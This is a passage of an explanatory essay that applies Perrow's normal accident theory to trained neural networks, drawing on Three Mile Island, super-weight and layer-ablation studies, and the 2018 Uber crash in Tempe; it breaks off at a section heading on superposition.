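# Are trained neural networks interactively complex in Perrow's sense?

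## What did Perrow mean by interactive complexity, and what is a trained network?

Normal accident theory tries to explain why some technologies have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and published it as a book in 1984. The theory puts the most weight on two properties of a system. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that the people in charge cannot understand in time. In a tightly coupled system, there is so little slack between the parts that trouble in one spreads quickly to the rest. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that no designer could have prevented. Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, calls such accidents "normal"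 because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

Writers on artificial intelligence have applied Perrow's theory to neural networks, the large adjustable mathematical functions behind chatbots and translation programs. Maas (2018) made an early case in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises it, AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex and opaque, they interact fast, safety is only one of their designers' goals, and developers race each other. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) emphasises that AI components make a system harder to understand and so bring more normal accidents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that nuclear reactors are better understood than deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) make the strongest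 claim in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, writing that AI systems fulfil "exactly the criteria" of Perrow's book. Their evidence is OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), output that is hard to control and inner workings that are even harder to understand.

None of this settles whether the network itself is interactively complex. Perrow's definition does not mention size, and incomprehensibility is only half of it. Perrow also wrote about whole plants, ships and organisations, including their crews, whereas a network may be only one piece of equipment inside such a system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that work on AI routinely ignores this distinction, since benchmark scores for fairness, safety or alignment describe a component and not the system around it. The theory's terms are also loose. Sammarco (2005),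 in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, repeats an older complaint that the theory has ill-defined concepts and no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling, and adds that nobody had extended it to systems that run on software. Perrow did not rule out that extension, and his 2001 encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, mentions software failures among the risks that people were only then beginning to recognise.

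### What counts as a complex interaction

Perrow's definition is on page 78, in the book's third chapter, and a HuffPost essay for software engineers reproduces it. Complex interactions are "those of unfamiliar sequences, or unplanned and unexpected sequences", and they must also be "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible". Linear interactions are those "in expected and familiar production or maintenance sequence", plus any that are "quite visible even if unplanned". Mathematicians use "linear" to mean straight-line functions when they describe networks, which is unrelated to Perrow's use of the word.

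Written as a rule, an interaction is complex when it is

(unfamiliar, *or* unplanned and unexpected) *and* (not visible, *or* not immediately comprehensible).

The first bracket concerns what people planned and what they are used to, and an interaction can fall into it even if an engineer designed it. Perrow's example is a faucet for demineralised water inside a reactor's containment building. A designer could have foreseen the need and provided the valves, but crews use the line so seldom that people forget about it. Ohio University's *Book Review* recounts that workers at one plant opened such a faucet to get water for cleaning before anyone had set the other valves correctly, and radioactive gas came out. HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes another wording, in which Perrow says the interaction runs outside the normal production sequence "either by design or not by design".

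Perrow illustrates the second part of his definition with a crane whose hoist fails, leaving its load about to drop on a boiler. Nobody planned for the load and the boiler to meet, but the interaction counts as linear because the operator sees what is coming and knows what it will do. The word "immediately" is also important, because an interaction is complex if the operators could not follow it while it still mattered, even if investigators reconstruct the whole chain months later. Perrow writes that the interactions in a normal accident are generally incomprehensible "for some critical period of time", partly because nobody can see them and partly because people who do see them do not believe them.

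The "and" between the brackets excludes much of what people casually call complex. An interaction that everyone expects, in a sequence that everyone knows, is linear even if nobody can explain why it works. This is a problem for any argument that goes directly from "nobody can read the network" to "the network is interactively complex". The two definitions also overlap. An unplanned interaction that people can see but cannot make sense of is linear because it is quite visible, and complex because it is not immediately comprehensible. The crane example suggests a sensible fix, which is to read "quite visible" as seen and understood at a glance.

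Both brackets describe an interaction partly through the people who encounter it. Saurin and Patriarca (2020) argue that the definition combines an interaction's visibility, its impact and the observer's familiarity with it, which could each be assessed separately. (They also attribute to Perrow a requirement that effects be proportional to causes, which the sentence on page 78 does not contain.) The criticism seems fair, and it means that the same interaction may be complex for one person and linear for another. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a patient-safety site's summary of the book, uses the operator as the standard and calls a system complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will lead to. Perrow writes mostly of designers and trained operators, so for a network the fair comparison is with the engineers who build and run it, not with members of the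 public using a chatbot.

Sammarco tested whether a tangled structure confuses people. Thirty-two people ran simulations of a simpler and a more complex version of a lighting control system, and rated each in a questionnaire. Sammarco separately drew the system's requirements as a graph and took 15 measurements of it, such as the number of independent paths from one point to another. Five of the 15 correlated with the ratings, and people found the system less predictable, less observable and less usable as its complexity rose. A lighting controller is very different from a reactor, and the threshold for counting a correlation was low (0.25). Still, the experiment shows that the structural and human sides of Perrow's idea can be measured separately and compared.

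### Parts, failures and Three Mile Island

Perrow sorts the things that can interact in a system into four levels. A part is something like a valve or a meter. Parts make up a unit, such as a steam generator. Units make up a subsystem, such as the secondary cooling loop, and one or two dozen subsystems make up the system, here the whole plant. These levels determine what counts as an accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) quotes a definition of an accident as a failure in a subsystem, or in the system as a whole, that damages more than one unit and so disrupts present or future output. A failure confined to a part or a unit is usually just an incident.

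Perrow names six kinds of component that can fail: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment (DEPOSE). In this sense, a confusing manual or a tired operator is a faulty component. RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on aviation safety, remarks that the interface between two parts could properly be counted as a part too, which would start to blur the line between a failed part and a bad interaction.

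Perrow needs that line to separate two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more failures follow "in an anticipated sequence". Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, gives the example of an electrical surge that affects an airliner's wiring. A system accident, also called a normal accident, involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". System accidents are rarer. According to Ohio University, American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these described accidents, and that perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of those accidents were system accidents, or roughly 15 to 30 a year.

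Downer explains why these accidents happen even though engineers guard against each failure. The odds against any particular chain of trivial faults ending in disaster are billions to one, so engineers sensibly ignore it. But a plant with millions of interacting parts has billions of such possible chains, so over a long enough run one of them is almost bound to end in disaster. Even a thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, more than any training course can cover.

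Three Mile Island is Perrow's model case. Two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but a maintenance crew had closed the valves in their path two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. Heat and pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened, as it should, and then stuck open. The control panel showed it as closed because the indicator light registered the command to close, not the valve's position. All of this took thirteen seconds. Coolant kept draining for 140 minutes. Meanwhile the operators, believing that the reactor's surge tank was about to fill up, cut back the emergency injection of water, as their training prescribed. This made the accident worse, and over half the core melted.

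The case fits the definition closely. Nobody had planned for these four failures to interact. According to *Accidents, Normal*, three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. The interaction was hidden because the plant had no direct gauge for the level of coolant in the reactor. It was also incomprehensible for long enough to matter. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valves, and nobody understood what was going on until a newcomer worked it out about two hours into the accident.

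*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) offers another reading of the same accident as a complement to Perrow's. It stresses that for years staff had met small anomalies at the plant with improvised workarounds, until these became standard practice. Perrow granted that people at the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he maintained that one was eventually inevitable even if they had, a claim that a single accident can hardly settle.

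Three Mile Island began with failures, and Perrow's definition of a system accident requires them, but his definition of a complex interaction does not. Ohio University conflates the two when it describes an interactively complex system as one in which two or more failures can interact in unexpected ways. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that accidents also happen when every component works and the combination is unsafe. For networks it is safer to keep to Perrow's wording on page 78, because a definition that required failures would exclude a network with no identifiable broken part from the theory before anyone had looked at how its parts interact.

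### Complex and linear systems

Perrow lists eight contrasts between systems with many complex interactions and systems with few. The first two columns below give the terms from *Accidents, Normal*, and the third describes each difference in plain words.

| Complex systems | Linear systems | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | Whether unrelated parts sit close enough to affect each other |
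| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | Whether one part serves several others, so that its failure reaches them all |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | Whether trouble can cross from one subsystem into another |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Whether other people or materials can stand in |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | Whether later stages act back on earlier ones |
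| Multiple and interacting controls | Single purpose, segregated controls | Whether adjusting one thing also changes others |
| Indirect information | Direct information | Whether operators read off the state of the system or have to infer it |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | How well anyone knows why the process works |

The rows of the table describe arrangements that make complex interactions more likely, and are not a second definition. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, which saves fuel but connects two subsystems through a single heat exchanger. If the exchanger fails, both subsystems are disrupted and the operators see the symptoms of both mixed together. On an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a breakdown near the end. The last row is typical of what Perrow calls transformation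 processes, such as chemical reactions, which people can run successfully without fully understanding them.

Tight coupling is a separate variable from interactive complexity. Two items are tightly coupled when there is "no slack or buffer or give" between them, in the words that HiddenCove quotes. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, supplies and staff are barely sufficient, and the only buffers are those that designers put in beforehand. *Accidents, Normal* gives examples of systems with one property but not the other. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, because people understand what is happening when it fails but may still be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because unexpected interactions are common but somebody else can take an absent teacher's class. Dulac and colleagues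 hold that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity by definition. The dam example suggests that it need not, though more links between parts surely leave more room for surprises. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues judged AI models highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model into another.

On pages 75 to 78 Perrow also qualifies the definition in ways that tend to be left out of quick applications of the theory. He says that, strictly speaking, only interactions are linear or complex, not systems. "Complex system" is shorthand for a system with comparatively many complex interactions, and it does not imply many components, many stages of production or sophisticated technology. Perrow counts building F-16 fighters as linear, though it is far from simple. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters therefore don't show whether it is complex in his sense.

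Complexity is also a matter of degree, so any verdict has to be comparative. Even the most linear system has at least one source of complex interactions, its environment, which affects many parts at once. The theory has done reasonably well where researchers have treated complexity as a matter of degree. Sammarco describes a 2000 study of oil refineries in which Wolf built an index of complexity from the number of process units, pipes and connection points. Refineries that were both highly complex and tightly coupled had more toxic releases, fires and explosions. The index applies only to refineries.

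Linear interactions predominate in every system, including nuclear plants. Ohio University gives rough figures: perhaps 90 per cent of interactions are linear in the systems most subject to system accidents, compared with 99 per cent in others. Complex interactions are therefore about ten times as common in the accident-prone systems. A network could be interactively complex even if most of its computation were orderly, though a single strange interaction would not be enough to make it so.

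### How a trained network works

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Text, an image or a sound goes in as a list of numbers, and another list of numbers comes out, which software turns into a label, a word or an action. Between the two lie the layers. Each layer takes the list *x* from the layer before, multiplies it by a grid of numbers *W*, adds a further list *b*, and passes every result through a simple function *f*:

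*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

The numbers in *W* and *b* are the network's parameters, or loosely its weights. The numbers in *h* are activations, and the position in the layer that produces one activation is a neuron. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

A neuron might have two inputs with weights of 0.5 and −1.5, no added term, and a common choice of *f* that replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 2 and 0, the sum is 1, and so is the activation. With inputs 2 and 1, the sum is −0.5, and the activation is 0. Raising the first input from 2 to 2.5 increases the activation if the second input is 0, but not if it is 1. Because the effect of one input depends on the other, a statistician would say the inputs interact, and a mathematician would call the neuron nonlinear. In Perrow's sense, however, the neuron is very linear, because anyone can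 see the rule and work out the result.

Nobody types the weights in. Training starts from random ones. A program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, and computes a single number, the loss, which is larger the worse the match. It then calculates for every weight *w* how steeply the loss *L* would change if that weight alone moved a little, and shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

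*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the step size. If the slope for some weight is 2 and the step size is 0.001, the weight goes down by 0.002. Training repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many times on successive batches of examples. The slope for one weight depends on the current values of the others, so the weights adjust to one another as training goes on. Engineers choose the number of layers, the data, the loss and the step size, but what each neuron ends up doing is a result of training.

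Most large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers, its vector. Each layer then updates the vectors in two steps. In the attention step, every position takes in information from itself and earlier positions. The layer computes a "query" from the vector at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from each of the positions it draws on. It multiplies the query by each key and converts the products into shares that add up to one. These shares set how much of each value the current position receives. In the feed-forward step, the layer processes each position separately with the kind of arithmetic shown above. Both steps add their results to the position's vector rather than replacing it. Engineers call this running total the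 residual stream. Through it, a late layer can use what a much earlier layer added, with no dedicated channel between the two. At the end, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks one, and the process runs again with that token added to the text.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on smaller and more selective material. Engineers may supply examples of good answers, or have people or programs score the network's answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, which is a form of reinforcement learning. In its basic form, fine-tuning changes the same weights that pretraining set, so a new behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, is not a separate part that someone could later remove.

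Bianchi and colleagues describe early machine translation programs that tagged parts of speech, transferred the words into the other language, and then generated the right word forms, with a check at every stage. This resembles Perrow's assembly line. A modern translation network does all of it in one go, without the checks. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* describes a deep network's function as spread across large parts of the network, through "complex interactions among parameters", rather than held in a module that people can read. The phrase sounds like Perrow's but means something weaker, that parameters act jointly. This is already true of a neuron with two inputs, and it leaves open whether anyone planned, expected or could follow what the parameters do together.

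### What a network would have to be like

A trained network is interactively complex in Perrow's sense only if it meets four conditions. Tight coupling affects how far trouble spreads, not whether the interactions are complex, so it is not one of the four.

- The network has distinguishable parts that can affect one another.
- Some of these effects run along sequences that are unfamiliar to the people who build and run the network, or that those people neither planned nor expected.
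- The same people cannot see these effects, or cannot make sense of them in the time they have to act.
- Such effects are common enough, next to the orderly ones, to put the network closer to a nuclear plant than to an assembly line.

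## What counts as a part of a network, and as the failure of a part?

In a power station, the engineering drawings largely settle what the parts are. A relief valve is a part, its job is to open and close at the right pressure, and it has failed if it sticks open. Diagrams of a trained network also show parts, such as weights, neurons and layers, but they don't give any of these a particular job, so it is hard to say what would count as a failure. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) defines reliability as engineers usually do, as the probability that a component keeps meeting its specified requirements under the specified conditions. Under this definition, a part with no requirements can't be said to work or to fail.

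### From single weights to circuits

A single weight is the smallest candidate for a part. It has an exact place in the network's arithmetic, but most weights have no function that anyone could name, and engineers can delete many of them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Jaiswal and colleagues that a pretrained transformer can lose 30 to 50 per cent of its weights, starting with those closest to zero, before its performance collapses. A weight also can't be wrong by itself, because a value of 0.5 may be useful next to one set of neighbouring weights and harmful next to another.

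Neurons look more promising because some respond to recognisable things, but they rarely have only one function each. Liu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Subramanian and colleagues, studied groups of neurons that hold knowledge about a relation, such as that between a country and its capital. The knowledge was spread over many neurons, the same neurons served several relations, and switching off the group for one relation could damage knowledge of another. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A neuron is a poor candidate for a part that can fail if it has several overlapping functions and nobody has specified them.

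Attention heads and layers have clearer boundaries, because engineers define them. A head is one of several attention steps that run in parallel within a layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. Some large models also split the feed-forward step into blocks called experts, only a few of which run for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small number of experts that are pivotal to a model's output. Engineers set the boundaries of all these parts, but training determines what each part does. Engineers require only that a layer read the vectors and add something to them, and a layer of random weights would meet that requirement.

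It is also doubtful whether a layer has a function of its own. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, using models from seven open families and about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of the families, the two additions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). At that value, a component of the later addition, one fifth of its total length, points directly against the earlier one.

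The pattern develops during pretraining. In one model, OLMo 7B, it was missing after 5 per cent of training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. They suggest that a layer produces candidate features and the next layer removes those that do not fit. If so, nobody can call a layer's output a mistake without looking at what the next layer does to it.

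A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents some property of the input or the computation. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then label each feature according to the inputs that activate it. These labels are an uncertain standard for judging whether a feature has failed, because Patrawala and colleagues note that they often have low specificity, meaning that the feature is also active on inputs that the label does not cover. If a feature labelled "dog" is active in a passage about wolves, either the feature has failed or the researchers have mislabelled it, and nothing in the network shows which explanation is correct.

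Circuits come closest to Perrow's units, because researchers identify them by a task. One well-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues described in 2022 in the language model GPT-2 Small, supplies the recipient's name at the end of sentences in which one person gives something to another. The task provides a standard for failure, which is supplying the wrong name. The circuit's boundary is less clear, because Wang's team also found "backup heads" that take over when the usual heads are missing, and it is debatable whether these belong to the circuit. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues concluded from the research at the time that the correct unit of analysis "still remains unclear". They worked with whole layers, while admitting that these were probably too coarse. The 2026 finding that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other makes the choice of unit harder.

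### Deleting a single number

Researchers can still test what a part contributes by removing it, even if it has no specification. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling fewer than 0.001 per cent of the weights in BERT, an early language model from Google, badly damaged its predictions, while disabling the same number of random weights had little effect. In RoBERTa, a related model, disabling the 24 weights that mattered most gave a prediction error of 5.23, compared with 2.03 for 24 weights elsewhere in the model.

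In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in an early layer of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta with about seven billion parameters. Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, and the model wrote gibberish. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model that guessed evenly among 100 tokens at every step would score 100. When they kept this "super weight" and instead removed 7,000 other unusually large weights, including some that were larger, accuracy fell only to 69.2 per cent.

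Part of the mechanism is known. The super weight multiplies a large input to produce an enormous activation, which stays the same size in the residual stream through all later layers, whatever the prompt. One effect is to lower the probabilities of very common words. Given a prompt that says summer is hot and then begins a sentence about winter, the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9 per cent.

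The super weight is the best case for treating a weight as a part that can fail, because removing it has a definite effect and researchers can judge the damage by the quality of the model's output. But the collapse that follows is weak evidence of interactive complexity. In Perrow's terms, the super weight is a common-mode connection, a single part that serves many others, and the damage spreads because the later layers have no buffer against its loss. The result surprised people when it was new, but engineers can now find the weight with a single run of the model and know what deleting it will do. This makes the collapse more like a component failure along a known path.

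The function is also not located entirely in that one weight. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the enormous activation, they recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues tried to improve OLMo-1B, a small open model, by training only its most important weights, which they picked by size. Accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 60.7 per cent to about 25, the level of random guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64.2 per cent. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes repairing OLMo-1B after a super weight was deleted. A small patch elsewhere in the weights recovered about 93 per cent of the lost performance, using a different mechanism from the original. A stuck valve can also be bypassed, but the replacement here was spread out and had no obvious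 counterpart to the missing part.

Subramanian and colleagues reproduced the collapse in five further models, using the locations that Yu's team had published. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although accuracy on the science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. They found no measurable effect in five other models and conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. That conclusion seems premature, because they had chosen the weights in those five models by size, which Yu's team had already shown to be a poor guide.

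### Deleting a layer

Removing something much bigger than a weight can do less harm. McGrath and colleagues studied a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that each began a factual statement, such as one about the sport that the baseball player Honus Wagner played professionally. They knocked out one layer's attention step by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then compared how strongly that step directly raised the score of the model's preferred next token in the intact network with how far the score fell after the step was knocked out.

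The fall was usually smaller than the direct contribution, though they had expected it to be at least as large because the loss might disrupt later layers too. For example, after they knocked out attention in layer 18 on one prompt, the attention step in layer 20 contributed much more than before. Some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the preferred token's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. If a step had been adding 10 points to the score, removing it would lower the score by only about 3. The team called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrew its severed heads.

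Most other attention layers barely changed, so McGrath and colleagues describe the layers of a language model as "relatively loosely coupled". But knocking out early layers did a lot of damage, even though they contribute almost nothing directly to the final score. Compensation also has limits when several layers are removed at once. *PIP* (2025) presents a method for shrinking models that removes only layers it does not identify as critical. In OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, perplexity rose from 16.9 to 20.4 when the method removed an eighth of the model, to 38.7 at about a fifth, and to 98.9 at 29 per cent.

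So a network can lose an attention step with little effect and yet break down when a single number is altered. These results come from different models, but they make it unwise to assign one degree of coupling to a whole network. Leveson and colleagues similarly object that Perrow gives all aircraft or all factories a single position on his chart, although designs within each industry differ widely. They would classify systems by how engineers have connected the parts.

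### Is self-repair redundancy or slack?

Perrow distrusts redundancy as a safety measure because backup devices add parts that can interact and encourage people to take more risks. Dulac and colleagues mention the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. Perrow does welcome slack, which makes a system loosely coupled.

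*Accidents, Normal* says that buffers, redundancies and substitutes are "fortuitously available" in loosely coupled systems, but exist in tightly coupled ones only where designers have put them. By this criterion, the Hydra effect is slack, since nobody built it in. Wang's team had suspected that backup heads were a by-product of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout.

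This slack is strange, though, because it protects against something that hardly ever happens. Attention layers do not wear out or jam in use. McGrath and colleagues make the same point, and conjecture that the slack may instead help during training, if gradient descent occasionally breaks a part of the network and the rest has to compensate.

Self-repair also makes a network harder to understand, which is one of Perrow's main complaints about safety devices. Someone who deletes a part and sees little change may conclude that the part was unimportant, when in fact another part has compensated for it. McGrath and colleagues warn against this inference and add that a network may withstand the loss of its more important components best.

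A further doubt is whether the parts of a network fail independently. Redundancy works well when parts fail at random, as Dulac and colleagues explain, but not when one cause affects both the part and its backup. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals at each joint, and the failure of one led to the failure of the other. The layers of a network all learn from the same data and read from the same residual stream, so a false belief common in the training data could appear both in a layer and in whatever compensates for it. The Hydra experiments did not test for this, because knocking out a layer is different from the layer learning something false. On present evidence, self-repair is a reason to call parts of a network loosely coupled with respect to deletion, but we don't know whether it helps against the errors that networks actually make.

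### Can a part fail if nobody specified it?

In the deletion experiments, a researcher causes the failure by setting a number to zero or swapping one output for another. In ordinary use, the weights stay as training left them. The network does the same kind of arithmetic whether its answer is good or terrible, and every neuron computes the function its weights define. One could therefore object that Perrow's theory doesn't apply to networks at all, because a system accident requires several interacting failures, a part can fail only if it has a specification to violate, and neurons have no specification.

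Leveson and colleagues reject the premise that accidents require failures. Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft. Its landing legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent. This was normal, and engineers expected it. The onboard software treated the signals as a touchdown, as specified, and shut off the engines, so the craft crashed. The legs, the software and the engines had all met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would affect each other.

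This reply shows that an interaction can be fatal even when no part is broken, but it applies only imperfectly to a network. Investigators could declare the legs and the software sound because both had written requirements to check against. Nobody intended a neuron to do anything in particular, so it has neither failed nor worked as intended.

Adaptive controllers, an older technology, offer a closer parallel. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes how these controllers adjust their own coefficients while they run machinery. If the machinery runs steadily for a long time, the controller gets too little varied information to determine the right coefficients, and they drift until the controller bursts into oscillation. The oscillation supplies the missing information, the coefficients return to sensible values, and the oscillation stops. No coefficient is broken at any point, and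 no engineer had specified what its value should be. People can still say that the controller misbehaved, because they required the whole machine to run steadily.

Leveson and colleagues also apply the standard to the whole system. They define safety as freedom from unacceptable losses and treat it as a property of the system rather than of its parts. A valve can be reliable by itself, but whether it is safe depends on its connections with the rest of the plant. Similarly, the parts inside a network need no specification as long as the network has one. Most networks have at least a rough one, since their developers want them to recognise pedestrians, translate accurately or refuse certain requests.

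Perrow's list of what can fail in a system includes the design, so it also allows this answer. A network that runs exactly as trained and still misses a pedestrian could count as a design failure. The word "failure" would then apply to the network as a whole, but not to its neurons or layers. The objection therefore succeeds against a narrow claim, that strict system accidents, which involve "multiple failures", take place between the parts of a network. Perrow's definition of a complex interaction does not mention failure, so the objection does not affect whether the interactions between those parts are complex.

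### The Tempe crash at two levels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reconstructs the sequence of events from the NTSB's files and other investigative reports. The last column of the table assumes that Uber had trained its object-labeling software, as is usual for this task, and that programmers had written the tracking and braking rules.

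| Time | What happened | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| From 5.6 seconds before impact | The system detects Herzberg and labels her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian | Learned perception |
| At each change of label | Her earlier positions become unavailable for predicting her path | Hand-written tracking rule |
| 1.5 seconds before | She is in the car's lane with the label "other", the software treats her as stationary, and the car adjusts its course slightly | Between perception and the prediction rules |
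| 1.2 seconds before | The label changes to "bicycle" and the software detects an emergency, but a function called action suppression delays any response by one second | Hand-written braking rule |
| 0.2 seconds before | An alarm sounds, but the car does not brake hard, because the design rules this out once a crash is unavoidable | Hand-written braking rule |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator starts to steer | Human supervision |
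| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes | Human supervision |

On this assumption, only the changes of label came from inside a learned model. Some combination of its weights and the sensor data favoured "bicycle" at one moment and "vehicle" at another. Macrae's reconstruction gives the labels but not the activations behind them. The cause may have been interactions that nobody could have followed, or the model may simply have scored the labels almost equally for an unusual shape. At this level, we can say only that one part performed badly.

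The changing labels became dangerous because of how the rest of the software used them. The system predicted where an object would go partly from its past movement and partly from a goal that it assigned to the object. It had no goals for "other" objects or for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so in Herzberg's case it depended on her past movement, and each time her label changed, it could no longer use that record. A steady label, even a wrong one, would have preserved the record and might have been safer for her. The one-second delay had a sensible purpose, to check for false alarms and avoid needless hard braking. At 40 miles an hour, the car travelled about 18 metres in that second, and police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear of it.

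The interaction between the perception model and these rules was complex in Perrow's sense. Uber's engineers apparently did not foresee how frequent relabelling would affect the tracking, and the operator could not have seen it happening. The engineers did understand it later. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had told the NTSB its revised software would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. But this later diagnosis does not make the interaction linear, because under Perrow's definition a linear interaction must be immediately comprehensible.

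At the outermost level, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its system was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber officials said their system was not compatible with the Volvo's brakes at the time. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of redundancy, which would probably have helped here. Five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. The operator that night was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

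People have long known that operators stop paying attention to machines that usually work, and the NTSB faulted Uber for poorly managing an "anticipated" risk. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* denies that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. In the classic system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong. By that standard, the Tempe crash was not a system accident either, even though a complex interaction played a central role in it.

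### How the level changes the verdict

A whole model is the easiest candidate to judge by Perrow's criteria, because it has a job and its owners can test whether it does that job. But interactive complexity concerns how parts affect one another, and a network that counts as a single part has no inner interactions to examine. At most, it can be an unreliable or poorly understood part that makes the surrounding system more complex, as the perception model did in Tempe. *Unsafe at any AUC* cautions that treating a large general-purpose model as one component may seem to reduce the number of interactions, but only packs "a vast array of components, inputs, and human discretion" into a single box.

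Treating each weight as a part has the opposite drawback. Every large network would look extremely complex, because seven billion weights form about 24 billion billion pairs. But Perrow warned against judging a system by the number of its components, and nobody runs or repairs a network weight by weight. Apart from rare cases such as the super weight, we can say little about what a particular weight is for or what its interactions with other weights would mean.

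The claim that networks are interactively complex is therefore only worth testing at the intermediate levels of heads, layers, features and circuits. These parts can be distinguished, and the experiments on self-repair and on neighbouring layers show that some of them strongly affect each other. This satisfies the first of the four conditions, even though the boundaries between parts are uncertain and a part's failure is judged by the network's overall performance.

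The choice of level also determines whose understanding matters. For the car in Tempe, the people who needed to understand what was happening were the operator and Uber's engineers; for the layers of a language model, they are the few people who can inspect its internals. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that what counts as a component depends on how much access a person has. An outside auditor may see a content moderation service as one component, while its provider sees a model, several filters, a queue for human review and a layer of customisation. Similarly, a hospital that rents a language model over the internet can apply Perrow's test only to its own staff, software and procedures. The model's developer can also apply it to the heads, layers and circuits inside, and may reach a different answer about the same network.

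## Do the learned parts interact in ways that nobody planned?

Some interactions between a network's features are by-products of how the network stores them. A network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then share dimensions and can interfere with one another in ways that no engineer chose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed how superposition arises in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

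### Why features share space

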